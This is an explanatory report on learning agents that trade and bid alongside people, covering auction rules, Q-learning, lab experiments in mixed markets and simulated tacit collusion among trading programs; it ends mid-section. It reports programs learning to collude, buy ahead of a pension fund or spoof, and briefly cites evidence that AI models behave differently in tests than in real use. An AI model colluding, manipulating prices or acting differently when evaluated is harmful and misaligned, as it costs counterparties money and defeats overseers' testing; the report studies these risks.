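# The safety of learning agents that trade and bid alongside people

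## What are learning agents, and where do they meet people in markets?

A learning agent is a program that changes how it trades or bids based on the results of its past actions, or that its developers trained this way before deploying it. Learning agents buy and sell shares, bonds and currencies, and bid for advertising space when someone opens a web page. People in the same markets trade against these programs, entrust savings or advertising budgets to them, or monitor them. Economists, computer scientists and regulators study these mixed markets because a program that searches for profit by trial and error can find methods that nobody designed, some of which cost other people money or break market rules.

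### Order books and the traders who use them

Most stock exchanges run a continuous double auction for much of the day. Buyers and sellers can post prices at any time, and a trade occurs when a bid to buy meets an offer to sell. Unmatched orders wait in a list called the order book. Orders with better prices trade first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of how trading rules have changed, calls this price-time priority. Five orders, starting from an empty book, show how it works.

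| Order | What happens | Best bid afterwards | Best offer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann offers 10 shares at $101 | The order waits | none | $101 (10 shares) |
| Bob bids for 10 shares at $99 | The order waits | $99 (10 shares) | $101 (10 shares) |
| Cara offers 5 shares at $100 | The order waits, ahead of Ann's because it is cheaper | $99 (10 shares) | $100 (5 shares) |
| Dan bids for 8 shares at $101 | Dan buys Cara's 5 at $100, then 3 of Ann's at $101 | $99 (10 shares) | $101 (7 shares) |
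| Eve offers 4 shares at $99 | Eve sells 4 shares to Bob at $99 | $99 (6 shares) | $101 (7 shares) |

The gap between the best bid and the best offer is the spread. Dan's order widened it from $1 to $2, and he paid about $100.38 a share although the best offer was $100 when he arrived. This book has little liquidity, meaning that a large trade moves the price a lot. Ann can withdraw her last seven shares at any time. Other traders read waiting orders as a sign of supply and demand, so an order that costs nothing to cancel can mislead them.

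A market maker stands ready both to buy and to sell an asset, and earns the difference between the two prices. Market makers risk losing money to informed traders, who know something about the asset's fundamental value (what it is worth given the payments it will make) that the price does not yet reflect. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to value, such as a need for cash. Trend followers buy because the price has been rising and sell because it has been falling.

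In a 1985 model that Aldridge reviews, Glosten and Milgrom showed that the spread compensates the market maker for trading with people who know more. Suppose a share is worth either $90 or $110, with equal odds, and one trader in five knows which. The rest buy or sell at random. When a buy order arrives, the chance that the share is worth $110 rises from 50% to 60%, because informed traders buy only in that case. To break even, the market maker must then ask 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 90 = $102 and, by the same reasoning, can bid no more than $98. Without informed traders, the spread would be zero.

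Kyle's model of the same year focuses on how the informed trader behaves. The informed trader hides orders among those of the noise traders, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total. Trading more heavily on the information moves the price closer to fundamental value, which increases price informativeness but reduces the profit on each share. If several informed traders all held back, they would earn more in total and prices would be less informative. Collusion in simulated financial markets takes this form.

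None of these traders needs to be clever for a double auction to be efficient, meaning that the goods end up with those who value them most. In Vernon Smith's 1962 laboratory markets, a handful of people who knew nothing of one another's values reached nearly full efficiency. Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people with programs that bid at random but could not trade at a loss, and efficiency stayed close to the human level. Aldridge concludes that the structure of the market accounts for most of the efficiency. That is fair, but efficiency does not determine how the traders divide the gains, and most of the worries about learning agents concern that division.

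### Auctions for advertising

Advertising space often sells through one-sided auctions, with one held each time a page loads. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a slot is worth $10 to an advertiser. If the best rival bid is $7, a bid of $10 wins and earns $3, while a bid of $6 loses the auction and earns nothing. If the best rival bid is $11, a bid of $12 wins and loses $1. Vickrey proved in 1961 that no bid does better than the true value, because an advertiser's bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay if they do.

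In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, so an advertiser who bids $10 for an ad slot worth $10 to them gains nothing by winning. To profit, they have to bid less, and how much less depends on what the others will bid. A person can only guess this, but a program can estimate it from thousands of earlier auctions. First-price rules therefore give every bidder a reason to learn. Display advertising moved to these rules from second-price rules over several years, and Google Ad Exchange switched in September 2019 (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2025, *Smoothness Meets Autobidding*).

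Few advertisers set their own bids. Most use an autobidder, a program that bids for them and needs only a goal, such as a budget or a target return. Suppose a shoe shop asks for at least $4 of sales for every $1 it spends. A typical sale brings in $80, and a prediction model puts the chance that this visitor will buy at 0.5%. The slot is then worth 80 × 0.005 = $0.40 in expected sales, and the program's starting bid is a quarter of that, $0.10. If the campaign is returning $5 per dollar, the program can raise all its bids by, say, 10%. If the budget is running out by noon, it lowers them. An autobidder like this counts as a learning agent because it adjusts its bids in response to past spending and sales, although the advertiser may think of it as a setting on a web form.

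Programs also differ in their objectives. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues distinguish utility maximisers, which maximise the difference between value and payment, from value maximisers, which maximise value while staying within a budget and meeting a target return. The shoe shop has asked for a value maximiser, whose objective doesn't reward saving money once it has met its target.

### How the programs decide

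Plenty of trading software does not learn. A standard execution algorithm follows rules written by a person to split a large order through the day in proportion to the usual trading volume. In practice, the boundary between software that learns and software that doesn't is blurred. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by a standards body that market participants run, describes an execution algorithm that uses machine-learned forecasts of price and volume but still splits and schedules the order by fixed rules. The interesting cases are those in which the agent learns the strategy itself.

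Q-learning is a common method of this kind. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the family of techniques in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that pay. The program holds a table with a row for each situation, or state, and a column for each action. Every cell contains a running estimate, Q, of the long-run payoff from that action in that state. After each action the program revises one cell:

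Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the immediate profit and s′ is the state that followed. max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in the row for s′. The learning rate α sets how much new experience counts relative to old. The discount factor γ sets how much later profit counts relative to immediate profit; at zero, only the profit from the present trade counts.

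A program in a calm market must choose between a large order and a small one. It estimates the large order's value at 50 and the small order's at 49.6. α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The program places the large order, earns 8, and pushes the price into a new state where the program's best estimate is 40. The new evidence comes to 8 + 0.9 × 40 = 44, so the revised estimate for the large order is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 44 = 49.4. This is below 49.6, so the program will place the small order the next time the market is calm.

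A Q-learning program usually takes the action with the highest estimated value in its table, but with some probability it ignores the table and explores an action at random. Programmers usually lower that probability as the estimates become more reliable, according to Goldstein in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a lecture on his group's simulations of such traders. The timing matters because if a large order does badly through bad luck when the program has nearly stopped exploring, the program may never find out that its low estimate is wrong.

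The textbook proof that Q-learning settles on the right values assumes an unchanging environment, but a market changes as the other learners in it adapt. Goldstein adds that theorists have no established notion of equilibrium for large learning algorithms that interact, and that market data do not reveal which traders use which algorithms, so his group runs simulations. He considers the results quite credible for real markets, more so than experiments on people, because being in an experiment does not itself change how an algorithm behaves. That seems right about the algorithm, but he seems to give too much credit to the rest of the simulation, where noise traders and trend followers follow formulas that a researcher chose.

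Research on bidding more often starts from regret, the gap between what a bidder earned and what the best single fixed bid would have earned over the same rounds. If u(b, t) is the profit that a bid b would have made in auction t, and b(t) is the bid actually placed, then over T auctions

Regret = max over b of [u(b, 1) + … + u(b, T)] − [u(b(1), 1) + … + u(b(T), T)]

Return to the advertiser who values a slot at $10, now in three first-price auctions with bids in whole dollars.

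| Auction | Best rival bid | Advertiser's bid | Profit | Profit from a fixed bid of $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 | $6 | $4 | $5 |
| 2 | $7 | $6 | $0 | $0 |
| 3 | $3 | $8 | $2 | $5 |
| Total | | | $6 | $10 |

No other fixed bid would have earned more than bidding $5 every time. Bidding $6 every time would have earned $8, and bidding $8 every time would have won all three auctions but earned only $6. The advertiser's regret is therefore $4, or about $1.33 per auction.

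A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero. One simple design gives each possible bid a weight, doubles that weight for every $2 the bid would have earned so far, and picks bids at random in proportion to the weights. After the three auctions above, a bid of $5 would be twice as likely as $6 and four times as likely as $4, $7 or $8. This version needs the best rival bid from each auction. Other versions use only the bidder's own results and learn more slowly. The guarantee is weaker than the name suggests, because it compares the learner with one fixed bid against the bids rivals actually made, and rivals who adapt might have responded differently to that bid.

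An LLM agent decides by prompting a large language model, which reasons in text and then acts. *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), a survey by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, uses "AI agents" to mean language models with access to outside tools, such as the ability to run code, use the internet or perform trades. An LLM agent starts with no table of payoffs for the market, but it has tendencies from its training and can adapt during a job by reading the record of its earlier trades. Unlike a Q-table, it can take an instruction such as "avoid large losses" in plain words and act on a news report. It is also slow by the standards of an exchange. FMSB sketches a currency dealer whose language models only turn news and analyst reports into a signal, several steps away from any client, while faster models set the prices. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a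 Bank of England speech, cites evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use, which weakens Goldstein's argument for trusting simulations when it is applied to LLM agents.

### How far adoption has got

Advertisers already routinely delegate bidding to software. Deng and colleagues (2024) estimate that more than 80% of online advertising traffic runs through autobidders, a figure Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues repeat. The estimate covers traffic, not spending, and includes autobidders of every design.

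Machine learning is widespread in finance, but fully autonomous trading is not. The economist Tobias Adrian told a central bankers' forum in June 2026 that models drive a large part of trading volume in equities, currencies and the most traded government bonds, and that high-frequency strategies rely heavily on machine learning (Adrian (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*). A 2023 study by the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, found that machine learning was widespread in algorithmic trading. The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) repeats that finding and adds that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not widespread and that people usually still design the approvals around it.

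In the third quarter of 2025, ESMA and national regulators asked some 730 European firms about their use of AI. The firms reported 836 uses, of which 10 were in algorithmic trading and 3 in high-frequency trading. Drafting, summarising and data processing were far more common. About 17% of the uses involved agents, and 5% had high autonomy, with no person in the loop. But a third of the respondents had ten staff or fewer, more than two in five came from Portugal or Malta, and only eight came from the Netherlands, where several of Europe's large high-frequency firms are based. Thirteen reported trading uses are still compatible with Adrian's account, because a handful of firms can generate a great deal of volume.

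Reported adoption is higher for "agentic" AI, meaning systems that choose their own steps toward a goal. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52% of the financial firms surveyed were at least piloting it, with 29% running pilots and 23% further along. These figures don't measure adoption in trading, because the sample includes insurers, lenders and payment companies, and four of the five most common uses of AI among them were back-office work.

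In February 2026, FMSB reported, based on discussions with practitioners among its members, that trading systems mostly use AI in small modules of larger systems, which people supervise and can intervene in. It also reported that, as far as its members know, generative AI does not trade directly. Breeden similarly said in June that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this "could change quickly". Her source was the FMSB review, so both statements rest on the same evidence from the industry.

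In a capital-markets survey reported in autumn 2026, nearly half of the firms had generative AI in production, but autonomy was still limited (Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*). A week earlier, professional traders had called fully agentic trading "a long way off", citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). Their jobs are at stake, so their forecast deserves a little less weight, though the surveys support their view of the present. Cryptocurrency markets may adopt agentic trading first. Bots already trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, and the head of the analytics company Nansen predicted in October that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028 (Ang (2026), in *Who's trading your crypto?*). He has a business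 in that market, so his date should also be treated with some caution.

### Where people stand, and what can go wrong

A person can meet a learning agent as a rival or counterparty, as a user who delegates to it, or as its supervisor.

Some people are the agents' rivals or counterparties, such as the day trader who trades against a program's quote, the advertiser who still sets bids by hand, and the pension fund that needs a week to buy a large block of shares. Goldstein expects people to stay in financial markets because they have sources of information that algorithms lack, even if algorithms read prices better. Other people delegate to an agent, such as the shoe shop or an investor who asks a chatbot what to buy. They set the goal and see the results, but seldom see the thousands of decisions in between. Others supervise agents at trading firms, where they can step in and have limits on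 price, order size and total position that work independently of the AI. Breeden thinks it is unrealistic to rely on a person in the loop for every action an agent takes.

Tacit collusion harms counterparties by keeping profits above the competitive level, without any agreement or communication, so that they get worse prices. Exploitation can harm either counterparties or the program's own user. A program may learn to recognise the pension fund's steady buying and buy ahead of it, as the AFM describes. A shrewd opponent may also learn to take money from a predictable program, at the expense of the user who relied on it.

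Manipulation means moving the price by misleading others. One form is spoofing, in which a trader misleads others about supply or demand by placing orders they intend to cancel. Ann could do it with her seven shares, and a program rewarded only for profit could discover it by accident.

Instability is mainly a problem for the supervisor. It can arise from herding, in which traders follow others' trades even when their own information suggests otherwise, or from many programs reacting in the same way to the same signal. Each program may stay within its own firm's limits while all of them sell at once.

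## What happens when people and algorithms trade in the same market?

In a hybrid market, people and algorithms trade with one another. Records from real exchanges seldom show which orders came from a program, so much of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, where researchers write the programs and know what every trader stands to gain. Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues survey these experiments in *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders* and conclude that programs, especially fast ones, often earn more than people in simple markets but may do worse in complicated ones.

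Many of the experiments build on Vernon Smith's 1962 design. The experimenter tells each buyer what a unit of an imaginary good is worth to them and each seller what a unit costs them, then pays them according to their profits. If a buyer values a unit at 300 and a seller's cost is 200, a trade between them creates a surplus of 100. At a price of 260, the buyer gets 40 of it and the seller 60. The equilibrium price is the price at which buyers want to buy as many units as sellers want to sell. The experimenter chose the values and costs, so they can calculate this price and see which traders earned more or less than they would have at equilibrium.

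### The first mixed markets

A team at IBM was the first to have people and programs trade in the same continuous double auction (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001, *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction*). Six people traded with six programs, and each group had three buyers and three sellers. The team tested two kinds of program, both of which learn from what happens in the market.

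One of them, ZIP (short for "zero-intelligence plus"), sets its price by adding a profit margin to its cost when selling or subtracting one from its value when buying. A ZIP seller with a cost of $2.00 and a margin of 10% asks $2.20. It raises its margin a little after a sale elsewhere in the market at $2.50 and lowers it after one at $2.10, though never below zero.

The other, GD (named after its inventors, Gjerstad and Dickhaut), uses recent bids and offers to estimate the chance that someone will accept each possible price, and picks the price with the highest expected profit. Suppose a GD buyer values a unit at 100 and estimates that bids of 70, 80 and 90 have a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of being accepted. The expected profits are 6, 10 and 8, so the program bids 80.

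Both programs could have acted far faster than a person, so the IBM team made them sleep between actions. Fast programs slept for about one second, and any new quote or trade woke them early. Slow programs slept for about five seconds, and only a trade woke them early.

The programs earned more than the people in all six experiments. *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems* (De Luca, Szostek and colleagues, 2011) reports an average surplus of 7,358 for people and 10,381 for programs, so people earned 29% less. Bao and colleagues give the gap as about 20%. Raw surplus is a rough measure because it depends on the values and costs a trader received as well as on how well they traded. People earned 87.6% of what they would have earned if every trade had taken place at the equilibrium price, and programs earned 102.6%, a gap of about 15%. The programs' score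 is above 100% because they took some of the surplus that would have gone to others at equilibrium.

Mixing people and programs also kept prices far from equilibrium, which the IBM team did not expect. Prices in earlier markets of people alone or programs alone had reliably approached equilibrium.

Six experiments are weak evidence for a general claim. De Luca and colleagues checked more than 150 papers that cited the IBM study and found only two with new experiments of this kind, and neither was a replication. De Luca and Cliff published the first replication in 2011, and the programs again outperformed the people. The best program, Adaptive Aggressive (AA), estimates the equilibrium price from recent trades and learns how much profit to give up for a better chance of trading.

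### Fast programs in lopsided markets

Speed does not always help a program. In a 2007 experiment that Bao and colleagues review, Gjerstad compared patient and impatient versions of GD. The patient programs earned the most, followed by the impatient programs and then people. Most of the people's shortfall came from human sellers, while human buyers did about as well as the buying programs.

Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2023), in *Speed traps*, tested speed much more thoroughly, with 746 students in 17 kinds of market. They used ZIP programs that acted about once every second or every five seconds. In a market like IBM's, with equal numbers of people and programs on each side, the fast programs beat people only as buyers. The quickest sellers tended to offer their first units too cheaply, and the quickest buyers took those offers. Overall, people and fast programs did almost equally well,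 taking 49% and 50% of the possible surplus in the working-paper version (Peng, Shachat and colleagues, 2020, *Speed Traps*).

The researchers then put all the people on one side of the market and all the programs on the other. In some markets they also cut the number of sellers to two or one. The table uses figures from the working paper to show the share of possible surplus that each kind of trader earned when everyone on the other side was human.

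| Role | People | Slow programs | Fast programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six buyers facing six sellers | 50% | 53% | 17% |
| Six sellers facing six buyers | 49% | 43% | 14% |
| Two sellers facing six buyers | 61% | 62% | 25% |
| One seller facing six buyers | 76% | 86% | 33% |

In theory, a seller with no rivals could take 89% of the surplus in this market. A slow program took nearly that much, more than a person did in the same position, but a fast program took only a third. The fast programs lowered their prices too quickly. When nobody accepted a fast ZIP seller's offer, the program cut its price and could cut it again about a second later. Buyers who waited could then buy one unit after another for little more than each had cost the seller.

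Peng and colleagues call this a speed trap, but the programs also differed in how they treated quotes that nobody accepted. Following IBM's design, the fast programs reacted to these quotes and the slow programs ignored them. A fast program that ignored them might well have held its price. ZIP also cannot detect that it is the only seller. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against quick concessions than against speed itself.

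### Speed and the exclusion of people

Johnson and colleagues analysed stock prices from 2006 to 2011 and argued that programs trade only with one another on timescales too short for people to react. In *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments*, Cartlidge and Cliff (2018) looked for the same split between machine-only and mixed trading in a laboratory.

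Cartlidge and Cliff recruited 24 students in four groups of six and ran six ten-minute markets with each group. Six AA programs traded alongside the students and waited 0.1, 1, 5 or 10 seconds between actions. People and programs received equivalent orders to fill, so if speed made no difference, half of all trades would be between two people or between two programs. With the 0.1-second programs, the share of such trades was clearly above half. With the 1-second and 10-second programs, the difference from half was not statistically significant. They call this evidence tentative and note that the share appeared to rise gradually with speed.

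Peng and colleagues saw the same pattern at a lower speed. When ZIP programs acted about once a second, 64% of trades were between traders of the same type, compared with 52% for the slow programs. This suggests that people don't drop out at any single speed, and that how a program reacts to quotes also matters. The fast programs did not shut people out, since more than a third of trades were still between a person and a program. In the session that the researchers show as typical, the fast programs traded almost only with one another at the start of each period, and trades involving people came later.

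This separation did not cost people much. In Cartlidge and Cliff's markets, the programs earned only 1.3% more than the people on average. Their lead was 1.8% at sleep times of both a tenth of a second and five seconds. Prices ended up within about 1% of equilibrium, so hybrid markets don't always have the persistent mispricing that the IBM team saw.

People had done much worse in an earlier set of seven runs at the same university, earning 96% of their equilibrium surplus when the programs slept for ten seconds and 91% when the programs slept for a tenth of a second. Cartlidge and Cliff later learned that these programs had a bug. Whenever the gap between the best bid and the best offer fell below 15% of the price, a program accepted the best available quote, even if it was a poor one. The later runs used a threshold of 1%, and speed had no significant effect on their efficiency. Cartlidge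 and Cliff attribute most of the difference to the bug.

The slow programs had the same bug, yet people who traded with them did slightly better than the programs. At high speed, people lost money but the programs as a group did not, probably because when one program overpaid, the money usually went to another. In a 2016 pilot study with ZIP programs that were free to trade at a loss, prices similarly settled when the programs slept for ten seconds but not when they slept for a tenth of a second. Cartlidge and Cliff infer that people can steady a market of erratic programs only if they can keep up with the programs. That would be a good reason to limit speed, but the evidence so far is only seven runs and a pilot study.

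### Who gets the gains

In the standard market that Peng and colleagues used, people alone achieved about 99% of the possible surplus, so programs could change who received it but could hardly increase the total. Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023), in *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, built a harder market, in which people alone achieved only 35% of the possible gains. The asset could have a high or a low value, some traders valued it more than others did, and a public announcement during trading revealed information about it. They then replaced one wealthy human trader with a program that reacted to the news immediately and, unlike ZIP and GD, followed fixed rules.

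One version posted its own bids and offers, much like a market maker. Markets with this program achieved 60% of the possible gains. However, the program kept almost all of the increase, and the average person earned about the same as before.

The other version only accepted quotes that others had posted. Suppose a person is offering a share at 50 when the news raises its value to 80. The program buys at 50 before the person can withdraw the offer, gaining 30 at that person's expense. Markets with this program achieved 43% of the possible gains, not significantly more than 35%, and the average person earned less than in an all-human market.

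The program that accepted quotes earned 49% more than the program that posted them, not counting the money each started with. A firm that chooses its software by profit therefore has reason to prefer the kind that accepts quotes, which takes money from people and adds little. Both programs made prices more accurate and less volatile, so a regulator who looked only at prices would consider both to be improvements.

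Corgnet and colleagues gave participants a test of reflective thinking and found that low scorers earned more when a program was in the market, while high scorers earned less. The median earnings of high scorers were 15% above those of low scorers in all-human markets, but only 6% above in markets with a program. Perhaps the programs took opportunities that skilled people would otherwise have used against the less skilled.

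In a market where trade creates no surplus, a program can profit only at people's expense. Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023) studied such a market in *Arbitrage bots in experimental asset markets*. Nine people traded two assets, A and B, and B's dividend was 24 higher than A's in every period. With five dividends left, B was therefore worth 120 more than A. Suppose one person bids 300 for B while another offers to sell A for 150. A program can borrow and sell B, buy A, and keep the difference of 150. It must then pay B's dividends while collecting A's, which costs it 120 over the five periods. It is therefore certain to gain 30. People generally miss such opportunities.

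Angerer and colleagues compared a fast program, a slow one that waited for four human actions before it traded, and one that posted quotes of its own. All three brought the prices of A and B closer to the correct difference, but only the one that posted quotes brought them closer to fundamental value. People lost modest amounts to the program, whose gains never exceeded 30% of the expected value of one trader's starting holdings, or about 3% per person when spread over all nine.

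Bao and colleagues report that, in an earlier version of this study, the slow program improved prices about as much as the others but earned only a fraction as much. If so, most of the fast program's profit came from trading first, which did not improve prices any further.

People do not necessarily gain from having their own trading programs. In a 2020 experiment that Bao and colleagues describe, Asparouhova and colleagues let participants trade by hand or deploy simple programs. Participants used programs in roughly 67% to 80% of trades, but those who did so earned no more than those who traded by hand. Price bubbles were as common as in markets without programs. The programs could only post quotes around a target price or accept quotes near it, and participants had to choose the target themselves.

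### How people adapt

People learn to compete with programs, sometimes within an hour. In Peng and colleagues' evenly mixed markets, a fast program that bought units earned 36 more per period, in experimental money, than a person with the same values. This lead shrank by about 9 each period, which implies that most of it was gone by the eighth and last period. People who scored well on a reaction-speed test also did better against the programs.

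People may also cope better than programs with extreme conditions. Bao and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Feldman and Friedman in which people generally earned less than adaptive programs but sometimes did better during crashes. In another experiment they review, one person at a time traded with a group of programs. People with a larger working memory earned more, and working memory mattered most when the programs were adaptive or the market was complex.

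People can trade differently just because they believe a program might be present. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2015) tested this in *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets*, using a market where an asset pays a random dividend, worth 24 on average, in each of 15 rounds and is then worthless. Its fundamental value therefore starts at 360 and falls by 24 a round. Participants had a printed table of these values, but people in such markets often create bubbles, pushing the price far above fundamental value before it collapses.

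The experiment had 216 participants, who traded in groups of six. One third knew that everyone in their market was human. Another third also traded only with people, but the researchers told them that a program might be taking part. The rest were told the same thing and did trade with a program, which kept the researchers' statement true. In the all-human markets, bubbles were clearly smaller when people thought a program might be there. This difference must come from expectations, since no program traded in those markets.

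A likely reason is that people buy into a bubble when they expect to sell to someone less rational, and they do not expect a program to be that buyer. Farjam and Kirchkamp cite two experiments that fit this explanation. In one, bubbles shrank when the researchers reminded participants that everyone else had answered the same questions about how the market worked. In the other, no bubbles formed when one person traded with five programs, knowing that the programs would trade only at fundamental value.

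Other studies found no such effect on prices. Bao and colleagues report that when Angerer's group told participants a program might be trading but did not include one, prices were no different from those without the announcement. Leal and Hanaki told some participants that they might meet a market-making program and others that they might meet a spoofing one. The participants' first price forecasts were higher and more volatile than in a group that heard nothing about programs, but Bao and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the announcements did not affect prices.

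Grossklags and Schmidt ran 18 sessions, some with a real arbitrage program. De Luca and colleagues report that markets with the program were more efficient than all-human markets when people knew about the program, and less efficient when they didn't.

The content of the announcement may explain why these results differ. Farjam and Kirchkamp showed their participants a cloud of words that earlier participants had used to describe trading programs, and said that the program worked as described. Angerer's group gave no information about the program's strategy. People who expect an unemotional, calculating program may trade more cautiously, while people with no particular expectation have little reason to change how they trade. Attitudes towards robots also mattered in the markets that Corgnet and colleagues ran. People with more negative attitudes made more trading mistakes when a program was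 present, and earned less than in all-human markets.

### Trained agents and language models

There is very little evidence on how people and current AI models trade in the same market. These experiments used either ZIP and related programs or sets of fixed rules, and none paired people with a Q-learning program or an LLM agent. Two studies from 2026 come closer to testing this.

Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, had people and trained agents trade together in prediction markets. Traders bought contracts that paid out if a published social science finding held up when other researchers repeated the study. The agents had learned from 402 earlier replication attempts and judged each paper by 41 features, such as its statistical evidence and the journal it appeared in. The human traders worked in the relevant field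 and received the paper itself.

Traders in these markets do not need to find a counterparty. A formula called the logarithmic market scoring rule sets the price of a "will replicate" contract from the number of contracts sold so far:

Price = e^(y/b) ÷ [e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)]

Here y is the number of "will replicate" contracts sold, n is the number of "will not replicate" contracts sold, and b sets the liquidity. If b is 100, the first 50 "will replicate" contracts move the price from $0.50 to about $0.62. Traders can interpret this price as a 62% chance that the finding will replicate.

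The markets covered 30 studies, five in each of six fields. Markets with both people and agents generally matched or beat markets of agents alone, except in marketing and education. Human knowledge should have helped most in education, where the agents had trained on only five studies, so a lack of training data does not explain these exceptions. With five studies per field, a single surprising replication can change a field's result.

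The researchers also tuned the market to balance the influence of people, who had $25 per market, and agents, who had $500 each. People have no such protection in real markets. In a survey, the human traders said they had relied mainly on their beliefs about the research and less on strategies for making money. The experiment therefore shows more about how people and agents can pool information than about what happens when they compete for profit.

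*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested recent language models, but compared them with people in separate groups. The researchers had 216 people, several leading language models and a set of purpose-built Bayesian agents (programs that update probability estimates as evidence comes in) play the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents earned the most, making aggressive proposals that other players often rejected. People and language models earned similar totals within their own groups. The language models made cautious, generous proposals that other models usually accepted, while people made proposals in line with norms of fairness and were rejected more often.

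Equal totals in separate groups do not imply an equal split when people and language models play each other. Generosity costs a model little when the other players are generous too. Against people, it could cost the model's user a lot, just as quick concessions cost the fast ZIP programs most of their surplus. Generosity could also lead to more deals and leave both sides better off. Only games that mix people with language models could settle this, and this study had none.

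## Can trading agents learn to collude without being told to?

Programs that trade on the same information reduce one another's profits, and all of them would earn more if each traded less. In simulations, learning programs learn to trade less without being told to cooperate or being able to communicate. In some markets, they sustain this restraint by punishing a program that trades too much. In others, each program has wrongly learned that large orders are a bad idea, and researchers disagree about whether that counts as collusion. None of these simulations included human traders, so they don't show whether the restraint would last in a market where programs trade alongside people.

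The question comes from research on product prices. In a 2020 study that Aldridge reviews, Calvano and colleagues let Q-learning programs set the prices of competing products. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish any program that undercut the others. Collusion should be harder in a financial market, because traders usually see the price but not who moved it.

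### Why informed traders gain by holding back

An invented example shows the incentive. Finn and Gita both know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price. Every share that either of them buys raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price. If Finn buys x shares and Gita buys y, Finn earns x × (12 − x − y).

| | Finn buys | Gita buys | Price rises by | Finn earns | Gita earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
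| They compete | 4 | 4 | $8 | $16 | $16 |
| They form a cartel | 3 | 3 | $6 | $18 | $18 |
| Finn defects | 4.5 | 3 | $7.50 | $20.25 | $13.50 |

When Finn and Gita compete, each buys 4 shares, because that is the most profitable choice when the other buys 4. Finn would earn $15 instead of $16 if he bought either 3 or 5. Their combined profit is highest if they buy 3 each. The price is then $6 below the share's value instead of $4, so the people who sell to them get $2 less per share. But if Gita buys only 3, Finn does best by buying 4.5.

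If they meet only once, neither has a reason to hold back. Suppose instead that they trade a new share every day, and that Gita will compete forever if Finn defects once. Defecting gains Finn $2.25 today and costs him $2 on every later day. With a discount factor of δ, those later losses are worth 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2δ ÷ (1 − δ) today. Finn therefore holds back if

2δ ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 2.25, or δ ≥ 9/17 ≈ 0.53

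*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) derives the same threshold for two traders in Kyle's model and a slightly higher one, 0.57, for three. A program that trades many times a day should give almost as much weight to the next trade as to the present one, so discounting future profits is unlikely to prevent collusion.

Detection is harder because noise traders also move the price Gita sees. If their orders rarely shift it by more than 50 cents, she can tell that Finn is behind a rise of $7.50 instead of $6. If they often shift it by $10 in either direction, she can infer almost nothing from the same rise.

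### A market of simulated speculators

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put Q-learning programs in Finn and Gita's position. Their market extends Kyle's model. A new short-lived asset trades in each period, much like an option about to expire, and four kinds of trader take part:

- Informed programs know what the asset is worth. The main version has two of them, and each chooses among 15 order sizes.
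- Noise traders place a random order.
- Information-insensitive investors ignore news about the asset. They buy when its price is below its average value and sell when the price is above it. They could be small investors who follow chart patterns, or pension funds that hedge a risk.
- A market maker sees the combined order of the informed programs and noise traders, and sets a price. It tries to avoid both a large inventory and a price far from fundamental value.

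Each informed program receives the asset's current value, the previous asset's value and the previous price. With 10 possible values and 31 possible prices, its Q-table has 3,100 rows and 46,500 cells. The researchers run every simulation 1,000 times and end a run only when no program has changed its strategy for a million periods.

The programs' profits are compared with two benchmarks. In the competitive benchmark, each trader maximises its immediate profit, given what the others do. In the cartel benchmark, the traders maximise their combined profit.

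Profit index = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 under competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. If Finn and Gita each bought 3.5 shares, they would earn $17.50 each, for an index of 0.75. They would therefore get three quarters of the cartel's extra profit by moving halfway from the competitive order size to the cartel's.

The programs' average index was above zero at every level of noise that Dou and colleagues tried. It was highest when noise was very low or very high, and dipped in between. In his lecture, Goldstein says the programs collude at both extremes "but not in the middle". This overstates the dip, because the paper reports a smaller effect there, not zero effect. The dip occurs where one cause of restraint gives way to another.

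### Punishment in quiet markets

When there is little noise and information-insensitive investors have a strong presence, the programs learn a price-trigger strategy. They trade cautiously as long as the last price was close to what cautious trading would produce, and aggressively after a larger price move. Dou and colleagues explain how the programs arrive at this strategy by trial and error.

Early on, the programs mostly explore at random and come to rate large orders above small ones in every situation. As they explore less, both therefore trade aggressively, which moves the price a long way and leaves little profit. They come to record low values in their tables for the situation that follows a large price move.

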